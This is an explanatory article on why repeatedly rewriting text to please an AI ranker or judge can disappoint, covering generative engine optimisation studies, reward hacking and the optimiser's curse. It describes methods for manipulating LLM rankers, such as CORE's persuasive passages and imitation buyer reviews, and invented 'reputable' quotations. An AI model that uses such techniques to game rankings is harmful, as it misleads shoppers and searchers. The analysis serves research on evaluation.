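# Over-optimisation when text is rewritten repeatedly to please an AI ranker

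## The rewriting loop and three ways more rounds can disappoint

A rewriting loop is an automated cycle that scores a text, edits it using the score, and repeats. Each round consists of one scoring and one edit. The score usually comes from a language model acting either as a ranker, which puts competing texts in order, or as an AI judge, which grades a text or compares it with another. People run these loops on product listings, web pages, essays, research papers and computer code, mostly because a model can score many drafts at little cost. They have to decide how many rounds to run and which version to use. Both decisions are difficult because a score can rise without the text improving.

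### A toaster and nine rivals

Suppose a small shop sells a toaster through an online marketplace. Shoppers describe what they want to an AI assistant in a few sentences. The assistant fetches ten matching listings, and a language model ranks them. The shop can't control the nine rival listings, but it can change its own description, so it writes a program to do that.

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation using Amazon listings and shopping requests adapted from Reddit posts. For each request, the researchers hold ten listings fixed, rewrite one of them, and have a language model rank all ten again. The score is the number of places the rewritten listing gains, so a move from seventh to fourth scores +3, and scores can range from −9 to +9. They average the score over many requests because a seller cannot know what future shoppers will type, and a description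 that suits one request may fail on the next. The toaster shop can use the same method with fifty requests it writes itself.

In each round, the program submits the current description together with the nine rivals, once per request, and averages the places gained. A model looks through the requests on which the toaster did badly and proposes a reason, such as the description not mentioning the width of the slots. Another model edits the description accordingly. The program checks the new version, accepts or rejects it, and starts again, until the score levels off or the money runs out.

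*Beyond Keywords* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in nearly this way. Its evaluator returns a rating with a written justification, an analyst turns the low-scoring cases into suggestions, and an editor carries out one suggestion per round. *From Experience to Skill* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the accept-or-reject step. Its editor writes several variants at once, and the evaluator rejects any that stray too far from the source document's meaning, then passes on the remaining variant with the highest predicted gain. The shop needs some check of this kind, because a description that invents a ten-year guarantee for a toaster might rank very well.

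The shop's ranker is a black box, a model the shop can query but not inspect. The program gets back only an ordering of ten products. If it asks the model for reasons, it gets more generated text, which may not describe what moved the toaster up or down. On a live search system, the writer of a page can see even less. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), the writer generally cannot observe the complete set of documents the system retrieved, the scores it used to reorder them, or the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Operators do release some information. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dashboard that Bing opened in preview in February 2026, which shows site owners how often Bing's AI answers cite them and which queries retrieved their pages.

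Many loops therefore use a stand-in for the real ranker. Bagga and colleagues use publicly available language models with a ranking prompt in place of a real shopping assistant. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small critic model to predict how much a rewrite will gain, and uses those predictions to guide the rewriting. This saves many queries, but the loop is then optimising for a predicted ranking, and the prediction can add errors of its own.

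The same description can also rank third on one run and fifth on the next, because language models usually generate output with some randomness. Setting that randomness to zero only partly helps on a live system because, as Martinez points out, the index of pages, the retrieval step and the versions of outside services can still change.

### Where else the loop turns up

The marketplace assistant is a generative engine, a search system that uses a language model to write prose answers from retrieved sources. Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews are other examples. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and described how these systems usually work: a model breaks the user's question into simpler queries, a search engine fetches sources, and a model writes an answer with citations in the text. The paper also introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" (GEO)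 for editing content so that generative engines cite or rank it more prominently.

Traditional search engine optimisation aims for a high place in a list of links. A prose answer has no such list, so Aggarwal and colleagues needed other measures of visibility. One is the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing the page. If a 200-word answer has 50 words in such sentences, the page's share is 25 per cent. A variant gives earlier sentences more weight, assuming readers are more likely to reach them. Visibility is easier to measure for the toaster shop, because a shopping assistant often still produces an ordered list.

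The loop can also run outside shopping and search. It needs a text that a model can edit and a grader that is easier to use than finding out the real result. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, run it on college application essays. A judge model grades the essay against a rubric and comments on it, and an author model revises it. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, run it on conference papers, most of them rejected. An AI reviewer criticises the manuscript, and a second system changes the code, runs new experiments and rewrites the paper.

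Self-improving agents revise text that they themselves work from. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the basic form used in automated research, in which the agent proposes a change to its code, runs a full training job, and keeps the change if the metric improves. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), the edits change the files that hold the agent's own prompts and procedures. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that every such loop relies on some signal to substitute for human judgment, and that the quality of that signal limits what the loop can achieve.

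### The score, the target and the version that comes back

The optimised score is the ranker's or judge's output that the loop tries to raise. The target is what that score is meant to stand for. For the shop, the optimised score is the average number of places gained across fifty invented requests in one model's ranking. The target might be the toaster's real visibility to shoppers, its sales, or buyers who are still content with it a year later, and these can diverge from one another as well as from the score. Bagga and colleagues treat rank as a reasonable proxy for clicks and revenue, based on earlier research into how people use ranked lists, but state that a better rank does not establish that users are more satisfied.

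In the essay case, the target and the AI judge's scores are more closely matched. Pan and colleagues use human ratings as the target and give the human raters the same rubric as the AI judge, so different written criteria cannot explain a disagreement between the raters and the judge.

There is also the matter of what the loop hands over at the end. Under the keep-last rule it returns the version from its final round. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, an early and influential design in which one model writes, criticises and revises its own output, state this rule outright: the last refinement is the output. Under the keep-best rule the loop returns the highest-scoring version from any round. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, build the rule into the loop's bookkeeping. If $\tilde{x}_k$ is the score of the version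 produced in round $k$, the loop carries forward

$$x_k = \max\{x_{k-1}, \tilde{x}_k\},$$

and a new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher. Chen and colleagues use a looser form. A selector model reads the whole history, original included, and picks the version with the best balance across several measures.

The two rules pick the same version when the loop rejects every edit that fails to raise the score, as the plain research loop in *Rehearse* does, because the last surviving version is then also the best. They can pick different versions when the accept-or-reject step only compares variants within a round, because the winner of round six may well score below the winner of round three.

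The choice of rule also affects what a chart of the run can show. A best-so-far curve cannot go down, even if later rounds made the text worse. Checking whether extra rounds did harm requires the score of each new version, including the ones the loop discarded.

### Three patterns

More rounds can disappoint the shop because the optimised score flattens or falls. It can flatten because, by round five, the description may already mention everything the ranker responds to, or the toaster may already rank first for most requests. A likely cause of a fall is that edits interfere with each other. For example, the editor deletes the slot width from the description to make room for the colour options, and the toaster drops on every request about thick bread. When the score stalls or falls, the shop wastes some queries under keep-best, but under keep-last it can also lose its best description.

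In a less visible failure, the optimised score keeps rising while the target stalls or falls. The editor has found phrasing that the ranker rewards but shoppers do not care for, such as a paragraph that restates the likely search terms in five ways. Pan and colleagues call the essay version in-context reward hacking, because it arises within the exchange between the two models, without any retraining. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Keep-best does not prevent this, because the highest-scoring version may be the one that exploits the ranker most.

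Luck explains the remaining pattern. The shop scores seven versions, and each score is partly due to chance, so the version with the highest score probably got a lucky one. When the shop scores that version again, the score usually drops. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. The description may still be good, but not as good as its winning score suggested.

A little notation helps to keep these apart. Put the score and the target on a common scale, and write the score of version $t$ as

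$$S_t = Q_t + b_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $Q_t$ is the target, $b_t$ is the amount by which the ranker overrates this version on average, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the random error in that one scoring. When the score stalls, $Q_t + b_t$ has stopped growing. When the score rises but the target does not, all of the growth in $Q_t + b_t$ comes from $b_t$. A lucky winner has a large positive $\varepsilon_t$.

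Over-optimisation in the strict sense means optimising a score past the point where the target stops improving or gets worse. Only a rising score with a stalled or falling target fits that definition. If the score has stopped rising, the editor is no longer making progress with this ranker, but the target could be moving in either direction or not at all. A lucky winner involves no lasting error in the ranker, since the error would vanish if the shop averaged enough scorings.

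### What to measure

The shop can reduce the effect of luck by having the ranker score each version, or at least the one it means to publish, several more times and averaging the results. Fresh shopping requests are preferable, because the original fifty were also a sample. Averaging brings $\varepsilon_t$ close to zero but leaves $b_t$ unchanged. A ranker that overrates keyword-heavy descriptions will do so every time, so no amount of rescoring with the same ranker can detect over-optimisation.

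The shop needs a held-out judge for that, meaning a human or model that scores versions but whose scores never guide the edits. Pan and colleagues use human raters, none of whom sees more than one version of the same essay. Vats and colleagues use a second AI reviewer and never show its output to the revising system. Bagga and colleagues use a loop to edit the rewriting model's instructions, and they keep two of their five rankers out of that loop for evaluation only. Human judges come closest to the target in most of these cases. A second model is cheaper than human raters, but it may share some of the first model's errors, and then part of $b_t$ stays hidden.

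The condition that the scores never guide the edits is easy to break. *Infinity Machine* grades each proposed change on held-in and held-out tasks and accepts it only if neither result drops by more than 0.03, a margin that allows for noise. A human reviews any gain above 0.3. These checks are sensible, but a long enough run can adapt to the held-out tasks too, because they help decide which changes are kept.

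The following invented figures show all three patterns in one run of the toaster loop, in which the program accepts every edit that keeps to the facts.

| Version | Places gained, single scoring | Places gained, average of 20 fresh scorings | Shoppers' rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Round 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Round 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Round 3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
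| Round 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Round 5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Round 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The fresh scorings show that 0.4 of the 2.4 places credited to round 4 was luck, and that the averaged score has been flat since then. From the single scorings alone, the shop would wrongly conclude that round 4 produced a clear winner and that rounds 5 and 6 spoiled it. Between rounds 2 and 4, the averaged score rose from 1.6 to 2.0, but the shoppers' rating stayed at 6.8 and then fell to 6.5. Keep-last returns the version from round 6 and keep-best returns the one from round 4, and shoppers like both less than the version from round 2.

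## Experiments that track the ranker's own score round by round

The simplest way to learn how many rounds are worth running is to run a large fixed number and record the score after each. Chen and colleagues did this for ten rounds. Their scores rose for about five rounds and then flattened or fell, and they concluded that longer runs risk over-optimisation. Their data do not establish that, because the score that fell was the same one the loop was designed to raise. More ordinary causes could produce the same curve, and some probably did.

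### Ten rounds on web articles

The loop, called MACO, edits web articles so that generative engines draw on them more heavily. Suppose the toaster shop also publishes an article about cleaning toasters. Before the first round, a query agent writes questions that the article could answer, drops the vague and repetitive ones, and runs a web search for each of the rest. Every round reuses these search results, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the search index.

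In each round, an evaluator adds the current article to the search results for each question, such as "why does my toaster smell of smoke?", and a reranking model picks the article's position. A language model writes an answer from all the results. A judge model then rates the answer on six metrics, and the evaluator averages the ratings over all the questions. The analyst and the editor then make one change, as described earlier. After the last round, the selector picks a version from the whole history.

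One small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, did all of these jobs. The test set, CC-GSEO-Bench, has 1,030 articles and 5,353 article-question pairs. The table gives average scores, which appear to be out of ten.

| Metric | What the judge rates | No optimisation | Loop without selector | Loop with selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation prominence | How visibly the answer credits the article | 5.83 | 7.12 | 7.47 |
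| Attribution accuracy | Whether the claims credited to the article come from it | 7.56 | 8.82 | 9.00 |
| Faithfulness | Whether the answer keeps the article's meaning | 7.41 | 8.68 | 8.96 |
| Key information point coverage | How many of the article's specific facts reach the answer | 6.98 | 8.75 | 9.01 |
| Semantic contribution | How much the article's main ideas shape the answer | 6.29 | 8.62 | 8.96 |
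| Answer dominance | How large a part the article plays in the answer overall | 4.88 | 8.56 | 8.82 |

Chen and colleagues compared the loop with fixed recipes, such as "add more quotations" or "use more technical terms". The best single recipe raised answer dominance to 6.02, and a sequence of four recipes raised it to 7.68. The loop scored higher than both, even without its selector.

One chart of the round-by-round results shows all six metrics improving markedly over the first five rounds, then flattening or declining. Another shows that the selector chose round five most often, rather than round ten. The text gives no figures for individual rounds, so the table is the best guide to how much the later rounds worsened the results.

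Using it that way requires knowing which version the loop returns without its selector, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. It is most likely the last one, because each round overwrites the article and the researchers contrast the selector with simply taking the final version. If so, the two right-hand columns compare keeping the last version with a loose form of keeping the best one.

On that assumption, keep-last scores between 0.18 points (attribution accuracy) and 0.35 points (citation prominence) lower than the selector. Averaged over the six metrics, the loop gains 2.21 points with the selector and 1.93 without it. The last version therefore keeps about 87 per cent of the gain, so the later rounds undid only a small part of the early improvement. The true loss may be slightly smaller, because a selector that uses noisy scores tends to pick versions that scored well by luck.

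The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if every run had stopped at round five. The selector chooses separately for each article, so it can take round three for one and round eight for another. A fixed limit of five rounds can't do that, but it might well have scored between the two columns, and it would have taken half as many rounds.

### Whether the decline is over-optimisation

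Detecting over-optimisation requires measuring the target as well as the score, and Chen and colleagues measured only the score. The same model judged the drafts, gave the reasons on which the analyst based its suggestions, and judged the final versions. They used no held-out judge, human or otherwise. They acknowledge that using one model throughout may have biased the results, and that questions written by a model may not resemble real searches.

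The experiments therefore show only that the ranker's score flattened or fell after round five. They don't show what happened to the target, either then or in the first five rounds, when the score was rising.

Chen and colleagues also credit the selector with preventing overfitting, which in machine learning means doing well on training examples but badly on new ones. The selector can save an article from a bad late edit but, like keep-best, it can't correct for a judge that scores too generously.

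The score and the target may have diverged, but the evidence for this concerns the rising part of the curve. The faithfulness metric compares the answer with the current version of the article and cannot check whether the article itself is true. If the editor inserts an invented quotation and the engine repeats it accurately, the faithfulness score does not fall.

The fixed recipe for adding quotations asks for ones that look reputable, "even if artificial". It raised the faithfulness score from 7.41 to 7.90 and the attribution accuracy score from 7.56 to 8.05. A reader who learned that the quotations were made up would be unlikely to call the article more faithful. Chen and colleagues warn that their loop could learn to invent citations because doing so raises its scores. If it did, over-optimisation may have been well under way by round five and would have appeared on the chart as improvement.

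### Forced edits, a ceiling, trade-offs and noise

The most likely cause of the decline is that the loop never rejects an edit for lowering the score. If $D_t$ is the article in round $t$ and $g$ is the suggestion that the editor chooses, then

$$D_{t+1} = \text{Edit}(D_t, g).$$

The editor's output goes through some validation checks, but under this rule the next round starts from the new text whether it scored better or worse than the old one.

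The analyst has to propose a change every round, and the editor has to carry it out. Early on this does little damage, because a typical article has obvious faults and most reasonable edits help. By round seven the obvious faults have gone, and each rewrite can still remove something good. For instance, the editor might shorten the toaster article's warning about unplugging the toaster first, and the answers might then stop mentioning it. The article is now worse, and the judge correctly gives it a lower score. The score and the target fall together, which is close to the opposite of over-optimisation.

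An easy test would be to repeat the ten rounds with a rule that discards any edit that lowers the score. If the curve stayed flat after round five, the loop had run out of useful edits. If it kept rising, the forced edits had been preventing better ones.

The rating scale is another likely cause, at least of the flattening. With the selector, five of the six metrics average between 8.82 and 9.01. The ratings also hardly vary between questions about the same article. For attribution accuracy, the variance within an article falls from 1.89 to 0.07. A judge that gives almost every answer a nine would produce figures like these. If that judge rarely awards a ten, an article's score can hardly rise once it reaches nine, and any slip will lower it.

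Citation prominence does not fit this account, because it stopped rising while it still had plenty of room to improve. It averages only 7.47 with the selector, and 61 per cent of questions pass the researchers' threshold for success, compared with 99 per cent for each of the other metrics. Perhaps a citation's visibility depends mainly on how the answering model tends to format citations, which an editor of the source article can do little about.

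Gains also tend to shrink because the most effective changes come first. When Chen and colleagues applied four fixed recipes in sequence, answer dominance rose from 4.88 to 7.68. Adding quotations contributed 1.14 points, technical terms 1.00, cited sources 0.42 and smoother prose 0.24. The recipes do not respond to scores, and smoother prose was also the weakest of the four when used alone. An analyst who fixes the worst fault first will produce much the same pattern.

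Trade-offs between metrics probably matter for some articles. If the editor adds ten facts about heating elements, more of the article's facts may reach the answer, but the credit to the article may be harder to spot in a longer reply. Bagga and colleagues found a clear trade-off between ranking models. One of their optimised sets of rewriting instructions gained 0.33 places with DeepSeek's model as the ranker and lost 0.21 with Meta's Llama. The loop chose instructions by their average across rankers, so a gain on one could outweigh a loss on another.

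Trade-offs alone can't explain the overall decline in the ten-round experiment, though, because the last version is on average behind on all six metrics. If it merely struck a different balance, it should be ahead on at least one.

Wu and colleagues settle such conflicts in advance by combining the metrics into one number. With their chosen weights, and with every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

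$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}I - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - A),$$

where $V$ is the page's visibility in the answer, $I$ is its influence on the content and $A$ is attribution accuracy. Suppose an edit raises visibility from 0.60 to 0.70 but lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80. The gain in the first term and the extra penalty in the last are both 0.05, so they cancel. Accuracy is also one of the ingredients of $I$, so the total falls slightly and the edit counts as a loss. A different choice of weights could make the same edit count as an improvement.

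The remaining explanation, noise, is a poor one for the average curve, since random errors over hundreds of articles should mostly cancel. Bagga and colleagues measured the noise in their own rankers by having them rank identical text again with different random seeds and different amounts of randomness. On samples of about 200 requests, the average gain never changed by more than 0.17 places.

Noise is a bigger problem for a single article. The benchmark has about five questions per article, so a couple of odd ratings could decide which round looks best. But if the true scores were flat from round five onwards, chance should spread the selector's choices over all the later rounds. The peak at round five therefore suggests a real effect, unless the selector is biased towards that position. Round five is the middle of the eleven versions it reads, counting the original. A language model's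 choice can depend on the order of its options, and Chen and colleagues do not report shuffling them.

Forced edits and a near-maximum score can explain most of the curve, even if the judge's scores are accurate. They also make round five a poor guide to other loops, because the turning point would presumably move with a longer rating scale, a worse starting text or an editor that makes no change when none is needed.

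### What the choice of version costs

The final score can depend on which version the loop returns. In an invented example, an article starts with a score of 6.0. The first five edits each add 0.4, raising the score to 8.0, and the next five each subtract 0.1, lowering it to 7.5. Keep-last returns the version that scores 7.5, and keep-best returns the one that scores 8.0.

Keep-last still achieves 1.5 of the 2.0 points of gain available here. Keep-best achieves all 2.0 without any new writing, since it only requires saving each version and its score. Both rules still require paying for rounds six to ten.

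Now suppose the same loop rejects every edit that lowers the score, and assume for simplicity that each new attempt is also 0.1 worse than the version it starts from. From round five onwards the loop tries five edits, rejects them all and stays at 8.0. Keep-last and keep-best return the same text, and a chart of the surviving version's score shows a plateau where the first loop showed a decline, although the editor is no better and the judge has not changed. So when one study reports a plateau and another reports a fall, the difference may come entirely from how the two loops treat failed edits.

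### Other loops and what their curves can show

A chart can show a decline only if the loop continues past the peak. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, from when gpt-3.5-turbo was a standard test model. They trained a small model to rewrite people's prompts so that chatbots would give better answers, using about 14,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a worse one. The rewriter normally runs once, but in one test they fed its output back in until it had rewritten each prompt five times.

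The test used 80 questions. After each pass, gpt-3.5-turbo answered the rewritten prompts, and GPT-4 and Claude compared these answers with its answers to the original prompts. Each pair of answers appeared in random order to reduce the judges' bias towards one position. The margin of wins over losses grew through four passes and then shrank slightly on the fifth.

This looks much like the ten-round curve, but the rewriter was never given the judges' verdicts, so no score guided its edits. It may have learned some of the judges' general preferences, since its training data included preferences from AI models as well as from people, but it could not have adapted to these judges from one pass to the next. A rise followed by a small dip can therefore appear without any optimisation against the judge.

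The dip could also be chance. In the ordinary one-pass test on the same 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the rewritten prompts won 48 comparisons, tied 7 and lost 25, a margin of about 29 percentage points with a standard error of roughly 10. Changing one question from a win to a loss lowers the margin by 2.5 points. Successive passes use the same questions, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than this standard error suggests, but a small decline may still be due to two or three answers.

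Cheng and colleagues noticed that their rewriter tended to return a prompt unchanged when it was already good, a little like a built-in accept-or-reject step. They think this is a main reason why repeated passes helped for as long as they did. When a prompt asked for a summary, however, the rewriter tended to alter the passage as well as the request, so the chatbot might end up summarising a different text, and repeated passes could make this worse.

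Bagga and colleagues ran a longer loop, with twenty rounds of scoring, to improve a single set of rewriting instructions that had to work for thousands of products. In each round, GPT-4.1 rewrote 100 listings under the current instructions, and four ranking models scored the results. Another copy of GPT-4.1 read the full history of scores and proposed new instructions, aiming to raise scores on the ranker where they were lowest without reducing them on the ranker where they were highest. As in the ten-round experiment, the new instructions replaced the old ones even if they turned out worse.

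The program uses a careful form of keep-best to choose which instructions to return. After each round, it also scores the instructions on 500 separate request-listing pairs, and at the end it returns the version with the highest average score on those pairs. The researchers then test that version on 2,000 further pairs, using the two held-out rankers as well.

They report ranks only before and after the whole process, not for each round, so their results can't show whether the later rounds helped or hurt. The closest evidence is a chart of how similar the instructions became to each other. The fifteen runs started from very different instructions, which converged quickly and had stopped getting closer by about the fourth update. This is consistent with most of the change coming early, but instructions can keep getting better or worse after they stop converging.

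Twenty rounds of optimisation helped the worst starting instructions much more than the best. The worst asked for a short story in place of a product description, and listings rewritten that way fell by an average of 4.36 places across the five test rankers. After optimisation, the loss was only 0.25 places. The best of the fifteen openly asked for a format that language models would rank highly, and their gain rose only from 0.14 to 0.16 places.

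Changing the model that rewrote the listings made more difference than running more rounds. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, the best optimised instructions raised listings by 0.29 places on average. When Bagga and colleagues gave GPT-5 a single sentence asking it to make a listing rank higher, the gain was 0.56 places. A shop with a fixed budget might do better to pay for one rewrite by a stronger model than for twenty by a weaker one.

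Some loops stop as soon as they succeed, so they don't show what further rewriting would have done. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called CORE that tries to move the last product in a list of ten to the top. It appends a passage to the product's text, either an argument for choosing the product or an imitation of a buyer's review. It then asks the target model to rank the list and compares the result with the desired ranking. If the similarity is below 0.7, it revises the passage and repeats the test, up to a fixed number of rounds.

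The method put the product first about 80 per cent of the time when it used the better type of passage for each model. But it stops at the first draft that passes the threshold, so if the third draft passes, there is no record of how the eighth would have ranked. Runs that reach the limit have longer histories, but no draft in them worked well enough, so we can learn little from them about what happens after a success. Stopping at the first good result also risks stopping at a lucky one, since the same passage may rank lower when the model runs again.

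Jin and colleagues also test a version that makes 2,000 small numerical updates to a string of characters, using a smaller model as a stand-in for the real ranker. It converts the result of the last update back into text, which amounts to keep-last. That may not be the best choice for such methods. Xing and colleagues (2025), who developed another ranking attack, RAF, found that a rival technique's best texts often came early, before its loss (the error it minimises) had converged.

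Wu and colleagues' loop, MAGEO, stops when the score plateaus or the edit budget runs out. It chooses among several variants in each round and plans the next round using a record of which edits helped and which failed. These features should make forced, harmful edits less common than in the ten-round experiment, though the best variant in a round can still be worse than the text it replaces.

The loop's scores are an AI judge's predictions, so a plateau means only that the predicted scores have stopped rising. The page's actual visibility in the engine might still be increasing, or might have stopped increasing earlier. Because the loop ends at the plateau, it will rarely record a long decline and can't show whether stopping there was right. Testing that would require continuing some runs past the plateau and checking the later versions on the engine itself.

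## Why the best-scoring version is usually worse than it looks

Suppose the toaster shop's loop has written ten descriptions, each with a true quality of 7.0 out of 10. The AI judge's scores are right on average, but each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two in three fall between 6.5 and 7.5. If the shop scores each description once and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 7.77 on average, even though the description's true quality is 7.0.

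Suppose a shop has an AI ranker score ten descriptions that all deserve 7.0, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten falls below 7.0 only if all ten do, which happens about once in a thousand runs. The top score tends to rise with the number of versions, and with twenty equally good descriptions it averages about 7.93. Averaging repeated scorings divides the standard deviation by the square root of their number, so scoring each description four times independently cuts it to 0.25 and lowers the average top score of ten to about 7.38.

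Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysis, in which a company estimates the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The company should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. With three equally good options, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With ten, it is 1.54, which gives the toaster's extra 0.77 points.

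Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that an optimiser who overestimates the result has not necessarily made a bad decision. Here the shop loses nothing by picking the top scorer, since no other description is better. It goes wrong only if it believes the 7.77 and concludes, for example, that its last few rounds added three-quarters of a point.

The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares the version with the highest score, $w$, with the version that is truly best, $v$:

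$$S_w - Q_w \;\ge\; S_w - Q_v \;\ge\; S_v - Q_v.$$

The first step holds because no version is truly better than $v$, and the second because no version scored higher than $w$. The right-hand side is the judge's error on $v$, which averages zero, so the left-hand side, the amount by which the score overstates $w$'s quality, can't average less than zero.

### When the versions really differ

A high score usually reflects both merit and luck, because the versions differ in quality and the scoring is noisy. Let the true quality $Q$ of the versions have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and let the scoring noise $\varepsilon$ have variance $\sigma^2$. If we ignore any lasting bias in the judge for now, the score is $S = Q + \varepsilon$.

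Because the noise is unrelated to quality, the variances add, and the scores have variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. The covariance between score and quality is $\tau^2$, since quality is all they have in common. If quality and noise both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the best guess at a version's quality is a straight-line function of its score, with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the scores:

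$$E[Q \mid S] = \mu + \lambda\,(S - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The slope $\lambda$ is the shrinkage factor, the share of a version's lead over the average that is real. The formula also applies to the winner. Because the errors are independent, once the shop knows the winner's score, the nine lower scores add no information about the winner's quality.

If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances are equal, so $\lambda$ is one half and half of the winner's apparent gain is real.

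| Versions scored | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.41 |
| 10 | 8.09 | 7.54 |
| 20 | 8.32 | 7.66 |
| 40 | 8.53 | 7.76 |

Going from twenty versions to forty doubles the amount of writing and adds about 0.1 to the true quality of the best-scoring version. The score also overstates that quality by more. Under this model, true quality never falls as versions are added, so the extra versions do no harm but add little for the work involved.

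Scoring each of the ten versions four times raises $\lambda$ to 0.8. The winner's average score is then 7.86 and its true quality is 7.69, so the overstatement drops from 0.54 to 0.17. The winner's true quality changes much less, rising from 7.54 to 7.69.

The winner's score overstates its quality more when the versions resemble each other, as they probably do late in a loop, when each edit changes only a sentence or two. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.14. The winner of ten then scores 0.83 points above average but is only 0.11 points better.

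An experiment outside text rewriting shows that a large search can inflate the winning score. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares ways of designing image transformations for training classifiers. Each method scores its candidates after one pass through the training data, and the researchers compare those scores with results after twenty passes. In a setting where the early score predicted the later result well, the methods that scored best also tended to perform best. In another, where the correlation was about zero, brute-force search had the highest average selection score of the five methods and the lowest average final result. Noise explains the inflated score but doesn't by itself explain why brute-force search came last. That could be chance, since there were only five methods, or its candidates may have been weaker.

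To use the formula, the shop needs both variances. It can score each version several times and estimate the noise from the spread among repeated scores of the same version. It can then get the other variance by subtracting the noise's contribution from the spread between versions. Ten repeats may be enough to estimate the noise. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) used the first ten runs of repeated queries to predict how reliable longer averages would be. Its predictions came close in 37 of 39 tests and partly succeeded in the other two.

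Shrinkage corrects the winner's score but doesn't help pick a better version. If all the versions have the same noise, the formula pulls every score towards the average by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found a similar result on language model leaderboards, where correcting the scores reduced the inflation but nearly tied models stayed hard to rank.

### What the model assumes

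The exact figures depend on the normal distribution, but Ben-Haim's proof works for noise of any shape, provided the judge is right on average. Whether the errors are independent matters more. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overestimated 75 per cent of the time, so the chosen option looks too good on average. If the errors always match, both options are overestimated half the time and underestimated the other half, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

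The toaster's scores probably lie somewhere in between. The ranker scores all ten descriptions on the same fifty shopping requests, so an unusually easy set raises every score. Such a shared error misleads the shop about how good its descriptions are, but does not change which one wins.

Clear differences in quality also reduce the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* replaced a set of simulation results after a reader pointed out an error. If three descriptions are truly worth 6.5, 7.0 and 7.5, and the judge noise is still 0.5, the corrected figures imply that the shop picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.27 points on average. The original figures implied it would overrate its choice by only 0.11.

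The table above also assumes that the fortieth version is as likely to be good as the first. This is false once the loop has run out of useful edits, and luck alone can then lower quality. Suppose the current description is worth 7.0 and every new edit makes it worth 6.5. If the shop scores the original and one edit, the edit wins 24 per cent of the time, and the winning version is worth 6.88 on average. If it scores the original and nine edits, one of the edits wins about two-thirds of the time, and the average falls to 6.67, even though the winning score is higher than with one edit.

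*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) makes a similar calculation for agents that edit themselves and accept any change that seems to help. If an edit lowers quality by 0.5 and the noise in the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.5, the edit passes the test about 16 per cent of the time. When it passes, the measured improvement averages about 0.26. When most proposed edits are bad, an accept-or-reject step therefore protects the text less than it seems to.

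In all these cases the judge is still right on average. Quality can also fall because repeated rewriting produces text that the judge consistently overrates, which the next section covers.

### Where a ranker's noise comes from

Random variation in a language model's output can change many of its verdicts. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of several judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases. Averages over many texts vary much less. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of language models, had one judge score 200 examples per task ten times. The remaining uncertainty in the averages was small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. Successive versions in a rewriting loop also tend to have close scores,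 so random variation can be as large as the difference between them.

How much this noise matters depends on what the judge is comparing. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. When one judge scored the same essay repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Essays on the same topic differed by about 117 points, so $\lambda$ is roughly 0.88 and the noise hardly matters for ranking different essays. Drafts of a single essay are likely to be much closer together. If they differed by only 43 points, half of the best draft's apparent lead would be due to noise.

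Setting the models' randomness to zero removed between 38 and 100 per cent of this variation, depending on the model. But Sunkavalli also measured how far each judge consistently favoured particular essays compared with the other judges, and the variance from these preferences was almost twice the variance between repeats. The preferences are part of the judge's lasting bias, $b_t$ in the earlier notation, so repetition, in Sunkavalli's words, "sharpens a biased estimate".

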